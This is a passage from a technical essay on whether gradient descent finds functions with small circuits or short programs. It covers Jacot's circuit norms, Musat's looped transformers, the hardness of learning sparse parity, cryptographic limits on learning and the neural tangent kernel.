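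Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of gates in a circuit or bits in a program, because these counts are whole numbers and have no useful gradient. It needs a quantity that varies continuously with the weights and is small only when the network is equivalent to a small circuit or a short program.

### Averages of hard functions

Jacot looks at how fast the circuit for a function f has to grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that stays within ε of f on average. The function has rate γ if, for some constant c,

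C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ)

With γ = 1, halving the error doubles the number of gates. With γ = 3, it takes eight times as many. For a given γ, Jacot turns the smallest possible c into a measure of how hard the function is:

‖f‖_γ = ( max over ε of ε^γ × C(f, ε) )^(1/γ)

The value γ = 2 is a natural dividing line because Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average by random sampling, take about 1/ε² samples to reduce the error to ε. Jacot therefore calls the range γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo".

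A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Convexity matters because minimising a convex quantity is comparatively easy, as there are no local minima to get stuck in apart from the global one. Functions with small circuits do not look like a convex set. The average of a million such functions seems to need a million circuits. Jacot's surprising result is that for γ > 2 the set is convex after all, up to a constant factor:

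‖f₁ + … + f_m‖_γ ≤ c_γ × ( ‖f₁‖_γ + … + ‖f_m‖_γ )

The constant c_γ depends on γ but not on the number of functions, m.

The proof uses multilevel Monte Carlo. Suppose we want the average of a million functions to within ε = 1/16, and each function has γ = 4, so it needs 1/ε⁴ = 65,536 gates. Building all million circuits would take 66 billion gates. The average of a random sample of 256 functions would be about accurate enough and take 17 million gates.

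We can do better by approximating each sampled function in stages, with a crude version first and then a series of corrections, each of which halves the error. Crude versions need few gates, so we can sample many of them. The finest corrections need many gates, but they are small, so a few samples are enough to estimate their average. Ignoring constant factors, the best allocation uses about 7,900 samples at the crudest level and two at the finest, with 246,000 gates in total. This is less than four times the number needed for a single function, and it would be the same for a billion functions. A random set of samples achieves the required accuracy on average, so at least one set must achieve it, and we can use that set to build the circuit.

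When γ > 2, the fine corrections account for most of the gates as ε shrinks, as they would for a single function. When γ < 2, the argument fails because sampling takes about 1/ε² gates, more than a single function needs.

This condition is awkward for the common-basis claim, because Jacot's convexity holds when the measure allows for functions that need large circuits to approximate. The set also includes easier functions, since a circuit small enough for γ = 1 is small enough for γ = 4. But a measure using the lower γ that fits these easier functions would not have the convexity that is supposed to make the search easier.

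### From weights to gates and back

Jacot's theorem is about residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. He measures the complexity of such a network by how many of its connections one could delete without changing the output much.

The importance of a weight is its size times the sensitivity of the output to it. Adding up the importance of all the weights gives

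R_lin(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

where θ stands for all the weights together. Now delete connections at random, sparing the important ones more often, and enlarge the survivors so that the average effect stays the same. About R_lin²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the output within ε of the original. For example, if a network has a million weights with an importance of 0.00001 each, R_lin is 10, and about 10,000 connections are enough for an error of 0.1. The size of the original network does not enter the formula.

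This calculation ignores the way deletions interact, so for the theorem Jacot uses a more cautious measure, R(θ). For each unit, it multiplies the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights by the largest value the input can take and by a bound on how strongly the result can affect the final output. Adding these products within each layer gives totals r₁, r₂ and so on, including one for the input weights and one for the output weights, and

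R(θ) = ( r₁^(2/3) + r₂^(2/3) + … )^(3/2)

R(θ) is always at least half of R_lin(θ).

A circuit is easier to convert into a network if the inputs are bits. Jacot writes the bits as +1 and −1, and replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLUs can compute each of these. The minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs unchanged, so a small change inside the network cannot grow before it reaches the output. R(θ) is therefore at most a constant times the number of gates, with an extra factor of at most √L for a circuit with L layers. For real-valued inputs, the network first has to convert numbers to bits, and it interpolates between points on a grid so that its output doesn't jump.

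To compare circuits with networks at all levels of accuracy, Jacot defines a rate for networks too. A function has network rate ω if reaching an error of ε takes an R(θ) of about ε^(−(ω−1)), and he defines a norm for networks in the same way as the one for circuits. Leaving out constants and some small adjustments to the rates, his theorem states that for ω > 1

circuit norm at γ = 2ω + roughness ≲ network norm at ω ≲ circuit norm at γ = ω + roughness

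Here roughness measures how abruptly the function changes. So if a function has small circuits and changes gradually, some network with a small R(θ) computes it. Conversely, any function computed by a network with a small R(θ) changes gradually and has fairly small circuits. The right-hand side uses a stricter definition of circuit size, which requires accuracy at every input and penalises depth slightly.

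The factor of two between the rates means that the size of a circuit recovered from a network can be as large as the square of the smallest circuit's size. Suppose the smallest circuit for error ε has S = ε^(−ω) gates. The corresponding network has R(θ) of about ε^(1−ω), or εS. Pruning it leaves about R²/ε² connections, or S². A function that needs 1,000 gates could therefore yield a circuit with a million. By the Occam bound, this raises the number of examples needed for an error of five per cent from about 300,000 to 575 million.

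Jacot suspects that the loss is this bad only when the best circuits have erratic intermediate values. He has a much better guarantee for functions composed of smooth pieces. If the hardest piece has d inputs and k bounded derivatives, the best possible rate is d/k and the network achieves (d + 3)/k. With d = 10 and k = 2, these rates are 5 and 6.5, whereas doubling the best rate would give 10.

Roughness also limits the theorem. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but no continuous network can be close to it everywhere, so its network norm is infinite. R(θ) therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

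Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, regardless of how much each weight affects the output, so it does not penalise R(θ) itself. According to Jacot, in deep fully connected networks this sum behaves more like a rank, a count of the dimensions that the function uses. Jacot's theorem does not address whether ordinary training keeps R(θ) small, and without showing this we cannot conclude that training minimises circuit size.

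### How fast the error should fall

Circuit size also gives a prediction about data. A circuit accurate to ε has about ε^(−γ) gates, and choosing it from N examples adds a squared error of roughly the number of gates divided by N. A more accurate circuit lowers the squared approximation error, ε², but has more gates to pin down. The best compromise is where the two errors are equal, ε² = ε^(−γ)/N, and there the squared test error is about

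N^(−2/(2+γ))

With γ = 2, four times as many examples halve the error. With γ = 18, it takes 1,024 times as many.

This is still much better than smoothness alone can guarantee. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. For an arbitrary function with a bounded slope on inputs of that size, the corresponding rate is N^(−2/3,074), so a thousand times as many examples would reduce the error by less than half a per cent.

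Jacot compares his formula with a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the test loss of language models fell as N^(−0.095). Setting 2/(2 + γ) equal to 0.095 gives γ ≈ 19. (Jacot writes 18, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.1.) He concludes that language is far into the range where his convexity result applies.

The comparison is loose because the formula is for squared error, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token. Part of that loss is also unavoidable, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, and the formula describes only the part that more data can remove. Suppose the loss is 3.0, and ten times as much data reduces it to 2.41, as an exponent of 0.095 implies. If 1.5 of the loss is unavoidable, the rest falls from 1.5 to 0.91, which corresponds to an exponent of about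 0.22 and a γ of about 7.

Slow improvement does not prove that the target requires large circuits either, since a learner that wastes data would also improve slowly. If γ were 19, halving the error would take about 500,000 times as many gates. Language would then be a poor example of a target with low circuit complexity, even though networks learn it well.

### Program length in looped transformers

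Jacot's networks perform a fixed number of operations for each input. Musat studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and extend their working memory by one position each time, so they can run for as long as a Turing machine. Every weight is an integer multiple of a fixed step δ and stays within fixed limits.

For any p ≥ 1, Musat measures the weights by the sum of |θᵢ|ᵖ. The choice p = 2 gives the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. He proves that, among all networks of this kind that compute a given function, the smallest value satisfies

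min (1/δᵖ) × Σ |θᵢ|ᵖ ~ K / log₂ K

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

When the norm is divided by δᵖ, a weight of δ or −δ contributes 1 and a weight of zero contributes 0. Larger weights contribute more, but networks with the smallest norm mostly avoid them, so the norm is in effect the number of non-zero weights. If the shortest program has a million bits, log₂ K is about 20, and the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight then encodes about 20 bits of the program, one in its sign and the rest in its position in the network.

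One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n non-zero weights. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, so Musat deletes it, which leaves at most about n units. To describe the network, he lists the number of non-zero weights in each row of each weight matrix, the column of each weight, and its value. The columns take log₂ n bits per weight and everything else takes a constant number. Adding a fixed program that can simulate any such transformer gives

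K ≤ n log₂ n + constant × n

so n cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program as a pattern of non-zero entries in a large, mostly empty b × b matrix. With k non-zero entries, there are at least (b²/k)ᵏ possible patterns, so each entry can hold about log₂(b²/k) bits. A small additional network reads the matrix one entry at a time, using one set of units to mark the current row and another to mark the current column. It moves the column marker at each step and the row marker at the end of each row. Another part of the network, which is the same for every program, acts as a universal Turing machine and runs the recovered program.

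The formula is exact in the limit of long programs but still inaccurate at a million bits. With the matrix that Musat specifies, which would have about 2,500 rows and columns, his proof uses about 375,000 non-zero entries, and the reader needs about 28,000 more weights. A better-chosen matrix would reduce the total to about 160,000, still three times what the formula gives. The norm also depends on the precision. Most of the reader's weights are 1 or −1. If δ is 0.1 and p is 2, these weights add about 23,000 to the sum of squares and the stored program adds less than 4,000, so at this length the norm would mostly measure the reader.

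Musat's theorem is about description length, so it doesn't depend on how many times the transformer runs its block. A small norm therefore doesn't imply a small circuit, and Jacot's version of the common-basis claim requires that implication.

Musat also shows that the network that minimises training loss plus a weight penalty gives nearly the shortest combined description of the rule and the data, provided the tasks are complex enough and the penalty has the right strength. For a combined description of a million bits, the right strength is about 20 bits per non-zero weight. Engineers choose the strength of weight decay by trial and error, so it may not be close to this value.

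Minimising the norm is different from drawing weights at random. Musat considers ever-larger looped transformers whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution. He proves that if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, almost none of the networks has a small norm, and if it stays finite, almost none ever produces any output. He therefore doubts that random weights give a function of complexity K the ideal probability of 2^(−K), although he leaves open whether some distributions with many non-zero weights might. Assigning each function a probability that shrinks exponentially with its norm also fails, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K but their norms grow only like K/log₂ K, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

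### The architecture decides what counts as simple

In a two-layer network, the link between weights and complexity can be exact, but the kind of complexity is different. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that match logical formulas one for one. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), sets out the construction in detail.

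The inputs are bits and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects one combination of bits. For example, a unit with a weight of 1 on a, −1 on b and 0 on all other bits computes max(0, a − b), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if any of its active hidden units is on. (A variant reverses the output.) Such a network is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. Each non-zero first-layer weight corresponds to one appearance of a variable, so the smallest norm of the first layer equals the length of the shortest DNF formula.

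By this measure, parity is extremely complicated. "Exactly one of a and b" is

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

with four appearances of variables. For k bits, a DNF formula needs a separate AND of all k variables for each of the 2^(k−1) inputs with an odd number of 1s, so its length is k × 2^(k−1). For ten bits that is 5,120, whereas a circuit needs 36 gates.

| Network | What the smallest norm measures | Accuracy of the match | Parity of 1,000 bits |
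|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, Mingard | Length of the shortest DNF formula | Exact | About 5 × 10³⁰³ appearances of variables |
| Residual network, Jacot | Circuit size, mixed with smoothness | Within a square | Fewer than 4,000 gates |
| Looped transformer, Musat | Program length K | K/log₂ K in the limit | A program of a few lines |

Mingard tested the effect of a weight penalty on functions of seven bits. The weights are not continuous, so he mostly used a random search instead of gradient descent. The search tends to accept changes that reduce the training error or the penalty. On the parity of four bits, the penalised search found the shortest formula, which has eight ANDs, and predicted every unseen output correctly. The penalty improved accuracy for parities of up to four bits, and on these the penalised search did almost as well as an exhaustive search for the shortest formula.

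For the parity of six or seven bits, the search without a penalty never did better than chance, and with seven bits, more training data made the predictions worse. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so each unseen input has the opposite output to its neighbours, the inputs that differ from it by one bit. Short DNF formulas tend to give neighbouring inputs the same output, which is always wrong for parity.

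These experiments support premise 4 in a network simple enough to analyse completely, and show that a weight penalty can strengthen a bias the architecture already has. But this bias favours short DNF formulas and disfavours a function that has a very small circuit. An argument that small weights mean small circuits therefore has to rely on depth.

Even when the match is exact, the minimum can still be hard to find. Finding the network with the smallest first-layer norm amounts to finding the shortest DNF formula, and Jackman lists a version of that problem as known to be hard. Mingard's exhaustive search is possible only because the functions have so few inputs.

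### Whether training finds the minimum

Jacot and Musat both describe networks with the smallest possible norm, but neither proves that gradient descent finds one. Musat lists this as a limitation of his results. For Jacot's measure, a proof that training always succeeds in feasible time would contradict cryptographic assumptions that imply some functions with small circuits are infeasible to learn.

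Jacot is hopeful about targets that break into parts. He shows that sums of simpler building blocks can approximate the functions in his set, where each block interpolates between the outputs of a single circuit. A learner could then look for one block at a time. Suppose a target is the sum of ten circuits with ten gates each. There are about 10⁴⁴⁷ circuits with 100 gates, but only about 6 × 10²⁴ with ten. Even the smaller number is far too many to try, so gradient descent would need some further advantage over brute force.

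His preliminary work suggests that in very large networks the barriers between minima disappear. Only saddle points would remain, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, and escaping each one seems to add roughly one sub-circuit. He has not proved this. For circuits that feed into one another, he expects learning to work only if the intermediate results are correlated with the final output, because otherwise nothing would guide the search.

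In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether training finds a simple solution when the loss function rewards one. Their objective is a description length, the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to correct its predictions on the training data. They prove that for transformers one can choose an encoding so that, as the networks grow, the shortest description is at most a constant longer than the shortest one based on programs. The proof resembles Musat's. A program takes the place of the first few inputs, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The constant covers the interpreter, among other things, and matters less as the data become more complex.

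To make this objective usable in training, Shaw and colleagues replace each weight with a probability distribution, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. A weight then takes few bits to describe if it can vary without harm, or if it lies in a narrow cluster that many other weights share. This gives the objective a slope, so gradient descent can optimise it.

They trained networks to compute the parity of a whole sequence of bits, and tested them on sequences with lengths outside the training range. Some networks started from random weights. For comparison, they also compiled a short program for parity into a transformer's weights and started training from those.

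| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data, but only the compiled one works on new lengths, and its description is more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the network found from random weights. The objective therefore ranks the solutions correctly, but the optimiser fails to find the best one. This shows that a penalty can strongly favour a simple solution without leading gradient descent to it. The result comes from a single task with an unusual objective, so it does not show that ordinary weight decay fails in the same way.

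Shaw and colleagues then looked for the cause in a much smaller case, a two-layer network that only has to copy its input. Training from random weights again led to a solution with a far longer description than one built by hand. The hand-built solution's weights fall into several narrow clusters, which shortens their description. During training from random weights, the clusters merged into a single broad one.

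## Small circuits that gradient descent cannot find

Shaw and colleagues' networks at least computed parity correctly for sequences of lengths seen in training. Training does much worse when only some of the bits matter and the network has to find out which. This problem, sparse parity, is the main counterexample to premise 5, that gradient descent reaches the simple function in feasible time.

### One hidden set among 17 trillion

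Suppose the input has 100 bits and the output is the parity of ten of them. If XOR ("exactly one of two") counts as a gate, nine gates compute the output. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so 44 bits are enough to name the hidden set. For an error of at most one per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the Occam bound gives

( ln(1.7 × 10¹³) + ln 100 ) / 0.01 ≈ 3,500 examples

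In fact 51 examples would be enough, because every wrong set gives the wrong output on half of all inputs. The table compares this target with the parity of 20 hidden bits.

| | 10 hidden bits | 20 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| XOR gates | 9 | 19 |
| Bits to name the hidden set | 44 | 69 |
| Examples, by the Occam bound | 3,500 | 5,200 |
| Candidate sets | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Time to test them all at a billion per second | 5 hours | 17,000 years |

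Doubling the number of hidden bits adds ten gates and 1,700 examples, but it multiplies the number of candidates by 31 million. Both targets are simple by every measure that premises 1 to 3 use. Premise 5 depends on whether gradient descent can find the answer faster than trying the candidates one by one.

### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries to study learning from noisy data. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the standard definition. The learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within τ of the average of q over the data, but never sees an individual example. For instance, a query can estimate how often the label agrees with the third bit of the input.

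Gradient descent fits this description closely. The slope of the average loss with respect to one weight is the average, over all examples, of a quantity that depends only on the example and the current weights. A step on a network with p weights therefore amounts to p statistical queries, once the slopes are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The tolerance represents rounding and sampling error. An average over b random examples typically differs from the true value by about 1/√b, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples.

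Such an average carries little information about a parity. If we write each bit as 1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Multiplying two different parities gives the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, which is 1 and −1 equally often. The correlation between any two different parities, which is the average of their product, is therefore zero. Geometrically, the parities are like perpendicular arrows of length 1.

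Any query can be split into two parts. Since y is either 1 or −1,

q(x, y) = a(x) + g(x) × y

where a(x) is half the sum of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and g(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) is the same whatever the target is, so only the correlation between g and the target carries any information. The values of g lie between −1 and 1, so as an arrow it has length at most 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, which means that at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ.

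For every other parity, a reply that reports no correlation at all is within the tolerance. With τ = 0.01, one such reply rules out at most 10,000 of the 17 trillion candidates, and the learner may need

1.7 × 10¹³ / 10,000 = 1.7 × 10⁹ queries

In general, the number of queries is about the number of candidates times τ². A theorem that Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1994, and that Reyzin presents, gives half this number. It applies even to a learner that only has to do slightly better than guessing.

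A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the number of examples each one needs. At τ = 0.001, 17 million queries might be enough, but each average would need about a million examples instead of 10,000. At any tolerance, the number of queries times the number of examples per average is about 1.7 × 10¹³, the number of candidates.

However, each batch of examples gives a slope for every weight, so a network with a million weights would make 1.7 billion queries in 1,700 steps. The bound therefore does not show that a large network must fail with ten hidden bits. With 20 hidden bits, the same network would need at least 54 billion steps. If the hidden set can be any subset of the 100 bits, it would need at least about 10²⁰ steps.

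In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the gradients that different targets produce at the same weights. For N uncorrelated targets, the gradient typically differs from its average over the targets by at most G/√N, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, that difference is about 10⁻¹⁵ × G, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to register reliably. This bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers or units does not remove the problem.

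They also trained networks with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs per input bit, which could express every parity. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits it was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Gradient descent does learn parities with few hidden bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that a variety of networks learned small cases of sparse parity in about n^O(k) steps, where n is the number of input bits and k the number of hidden ones, which is close to the lower bound for statistical queries. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, but their analysis shows steady progress throughout rather than a blind search. The average gradient slightly favours the hidden bits, and training gradually amplifies this difference long before it affects the error.

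Other classes of functions are also hard because they contain parities. A decision tree classifies an input by checking one bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which one it checks next. A tree with 1,023 checks can compute the parity of any ten bits. If there are 1,024 input bits, there are 3 × 10²³ such parities, so at a tolerance of 0.01, a learner that can handle every tree of this size may need about 10¹⁹ queries. Furman and colleagues point out that such results guarantee only that some targets in a class are hard, and most of the others may be easy.

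### Solving parity with algebra

A different method solves parity quickly. Go back to bits that are 0 or 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns s₁, s₂ and so on, with arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the earlier example with three bits, suppose the learner sees 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0. The equations are

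s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden bits are the first and the third.

Gaussian elimination can learn parity by treating each example as a linear equation. For 100 bits, 107 random examples are enough to determine the hidden set with 99 per cent confidence, and solving the equations takes roughly a million elementary operations, whether the set has ten members or 50. The difficulty therefore comes from gradient descent rather than from parity itself. Elimination combines individual equations, which are lost when gradient descent averages over thousands of examples.

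Elimination works poorly when some labels are wrong, because adding examples together compounds their errors. If one label in ten is wrong, adding up 50 examples gives an equation that is correct with a probability of only 50.0007 per cent, barely better than chance. The fastest method that Reyzin's survey reports for noisy parity comes from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003). Its running time is 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential, and Reyzin writes that most researchers believe no efficient method exists.

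Learning from averages is much more robust to random errors. Kearns proved that any efficient learner that uses only statistical queries can be converted into one that tolerates randomly flipped labels. The averaging that prevents gradient descent from finding a parity therefore also helps it learn from imperfect data.

### When the target is known in advance

The query bound depends on the number of candidate functions, so it gives no useful limit when there is only one. A learner that knows the target will be the parity of all 100 bits can just output that function. Yet networks that start from random weights fail to learn this parity too.

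Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, set out to explain this failure. Earlier proofs show that every algorithm fails on some parity, but it may be a different one for each algorithm. They also allow the error in each reply to be chosen to hinder the learner as much as possible, which is not how errors arise in real training. Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera had already proved that training fails on particular parities, such as those that involve half of the input bits. Their argument relies on there being many sets of the same size, so it does not cover the parity of all the bits, because only one set contains every bit.

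Shoshani and Shamir prove that training fails on any particular parity of k bits if k is large enough, including the parity of all the bits. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with normally distributed starting weights, and the inputs are uniformly random. The loss is minus the correlation between the network's output and the parity, so a perfect network has a loss of −1. Each step follows the exact average gradient plus random noise. The correlation almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k.

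In the proof, the slope for a unit's incoming weights depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is switched on. For a unit with random weights, the square of this correlation averages less than 6e^(−k/4), or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 100 bits. A unit that gives every bit the same weight can have a far larger correlation, of order 1/√k. Useful slopes therefore exist, but only in a tiny part of weight space. Elsewhere the noise is much larger than the slope, so the weights wander at random and almost never reach that part.

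The theorem applies only to very large parities. For example, with 2,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden units, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a million steps, the parity must involve about 1,500 bits or more. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows with the number of bits, but not why networks already have trouble learning parities of 30 bits.

The correlation loss is also unusual. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir have a proof only for a single ReLU. They leave open the cases of deeper networks and stochastic gradient descent, but conjecture that parity is hard for a very wide range of architectures.

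### Networks built to imitate other learners

Stochastic gradient descent can compute each slope from a single example instead of averaging over many. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this to prove that if some algorithm can learn a class of targets from examples in polynomial time, then so can stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size. The network's design does not depend on which target in the class it has to learn.

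The construction turns the network into a computer. Some weights serve as memory, the gradient updates write to them, and the rest of the network is set up so that each update carries out part of the algorithm. For parity, the algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

Abbe and Sandon also prove that the result fails for gradients averaged over all the data. With even a tiny amount of random noise in each step, training can't learn a random parity of n bits within 2^(n/10) steps, whatever the starting network. Gaussian elimination would still find the parity with the same amount of noise in the labels.

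Most training uses batches, which lie between these extremes. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that what such training can learn depends on the batch size, b, and the gradient's rounding error, ρ. In a batch of 1,000, the share of examples with any given property is a multiple of 0.001. If the error is less than half of that, the learner can recover the exact count. It can then count the examples that start with a particular string of bits, lengthening the string with each new batch until exactly one example matches. At that point it can read the rest of that example. When the learner has to get these counts from gradients, the method works whenever ρ is less than 1/(8b). When bρ² is large, however, stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a learner that uses statistical queries.

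A rounding error of 2⁻²⁴, roughly that of 32-bit arithmetic, allows batches of up to two million examples, so the query bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity in practice. For ordinary networks, the evidence that it fails comes from experiments such as those of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and from proofs for more restricted settings.

The construction still does not help an ordinary network, which starts from random weights and has no learning algorithm built in. Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity again if there is enough noise in the starting weights and the updates, provided the learning rate is small and the slopes stay moderate. In their successful network, gradient descent only runs the learning algorithm that the designers put there. The result does show that success depends on the starting network as well as on the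 target, so no measure of the target alone can predict whether training will succeed.

### Functions that no efficient learner can find

Imitating other algorithms does not help gradient descent if they all fail too. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. The natural proofs barrier depends on functions of this kind. A short random key picks out one function, and anyone with the key can compute it in polynomial time.

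Without the key, no feasible test can tell the function from a truly random one, even if it chooses the inputs. A learner that predicted the outputs any better than chance would provide such a test, so no feasible learner can do it. Yet with a 128-bit key, the Occam bound requires only about 9,300 examples to learn one output bit to within one per cent. The examples contain enough information to identify the function, but no feasible computation can extract it.

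Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found equally hard targets among much simpler circuits. They started from public-key encryption. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, Alice publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send her the message 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Alice uses her secret number, 7, to compute 31⁷, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper, Eve, can work out the secret number if she can factor 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer when the number has thousands of digits.

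Eve can encrypt any message, because the method is public. Each message she encrypts gives her an example of the decryption function, with the encrypted message as the input and the original as the output. A small circuit with Alice's secret number wired in computes this function. If a learning algorithm could find the function from such examples, Eve could break the cipher.

Kearns and Valiant extended this argument to Boolean formulas of polynomial size and to threshold circuits of fixed depth, which are much like neural networks with a few layers. A polynomial-time algorithm that learned either class even slightly better than guessing could break RSA. This holds for any representation of the learner's answer that can be evaluated efficiently, so a different kind of network would not help.

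These results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved, namely that one-way functions exist and that breaking ciphers such as RSA is infeasible.

### Which versions of the claim survive

Premise 5 is false if it means that gradient descent can find every function with a small circuit. Replacing circuit size with another of the measures under discussion does not help, because the parity of 20 hidden bits has a short description, can be computed in polynomial time and is compositionally sparse. Poggio's later argument, in which compositional sparsity explains all three puzzles, therefore fails for convergence unless he adds a condition on the target function. Jacot's and Furman's versions need such a condition too, since parities have both small circuits and short programs.

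The earlier premises are unaffected, because none of them requires a feasible search. Low complexity also remains necessary for successful training. Training that takes a feasible number of steps can only produce a network of feasible size, which is a fairly small circuit. No feasible training method can therefore learn a function that small circuits cannot approximate. This supports a weaker version of the common-basis claim, in which low complexity is necessary for representation, generalisation and convergence but does not guarantee convergence.

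A stronger version might hold for targets whose parts are easier to find. Danhofer and colleagues note that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there are training examples for each of its pieces. An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrates this. Each input was a set of k small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the lines' directions. A network trained only on this label learned slowly, and made no progress when k was large enough. Another network also received the direction of each line during training, and learned much faster. The target had the same circuit in both cases, so circuit size can't explain the difference.

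Ordinary training data rarely include labels for the intermediate steps, and Jacot expects training to find those steps only if they are correlated with the final output. In sparse parity, no group of fewer than k bits has any correlation with the output. Any version of the common-basis claim that covers convergence must therefore rely partly on whatever property distinguishes practical targets from sparse parity.

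## Why training reaches a low loss, and what extra width buys

On most tasks that engineers choose, unlike parity, gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero. Theorists have proved that it does so for any labels if the network is wide enough. Premise 5 requires more than a low loss, but an explanation of convergence has to start with why the loss falls.

### Fitting with as few units as possible

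If some weights let a single threshold unit classify every training example correctly, linear programming finds them in polynomial time. Fitting a network of three units is much harder. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that when two threshold units feed into a third, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights for the network fit a given set of examples. Each of the two hidden units divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the right place for one boundary depends on where the other is.

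Fitting the training data is easy again when the network has as many hidden units as there are examples. The construction that Zhang and colleagues used to fit arbitrary labels gives the weights directly, one unit at a time. The worst-case difficulty therefore applies only when the network must be as small as possible.

Experiments on parity show a milder version of the same effect. Barak and colleagues trained networks with exactly k hidden units, the fewest their two-layer designs need to compute the parity of k bits. Some runs ended at suboptimal weights. The researchers counted a design as successful if at least a fifth of its runs reached perfect accuracy. Networks with ten or more units met this standard with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, but the smallest networks needed batches of at least 16.

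### The kernel regime

The best-known convergence proofs rely on the fact that in a very wide network, no single weight has to move far. Consider a network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs. It multiplies the output of each one by 1 or −1, adds the results and divides by √N. If all the units contribute equally, the network's output changes by 1 when each unit's own output changes by only 1/√N. With a million units, that is one thousandth. Very few ReLUs then cross from their flat side to their sloped side during training, and a linear formula describes the network well:

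f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀) · g(x)

The starting weights are w₀, and g(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at w₀. Because the formula is linear in w, the squared loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

We can also calculate how fast the training errors shrink. Let e be the list of errors, and let K be a table whose entry for examples i and j is g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ). A gradient step of size η changes the errors from e to e − ηKe. Suppose there are two examples, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. With η = 0.5, each step multiplies the average of the two errors by 0.25 and the difference between them by 0.75. After 20 steps, both are below 0.4 per cent of their starting size. With more examples, the errors still shrink to zero if the step size is small enough and no example's g is a weighted sum of the others'.

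Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced K in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel. That year, Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks to zero training loss. Early proofs like this one require a width that grows as a high power of the number of examples, so they do not cover networks of practical size.

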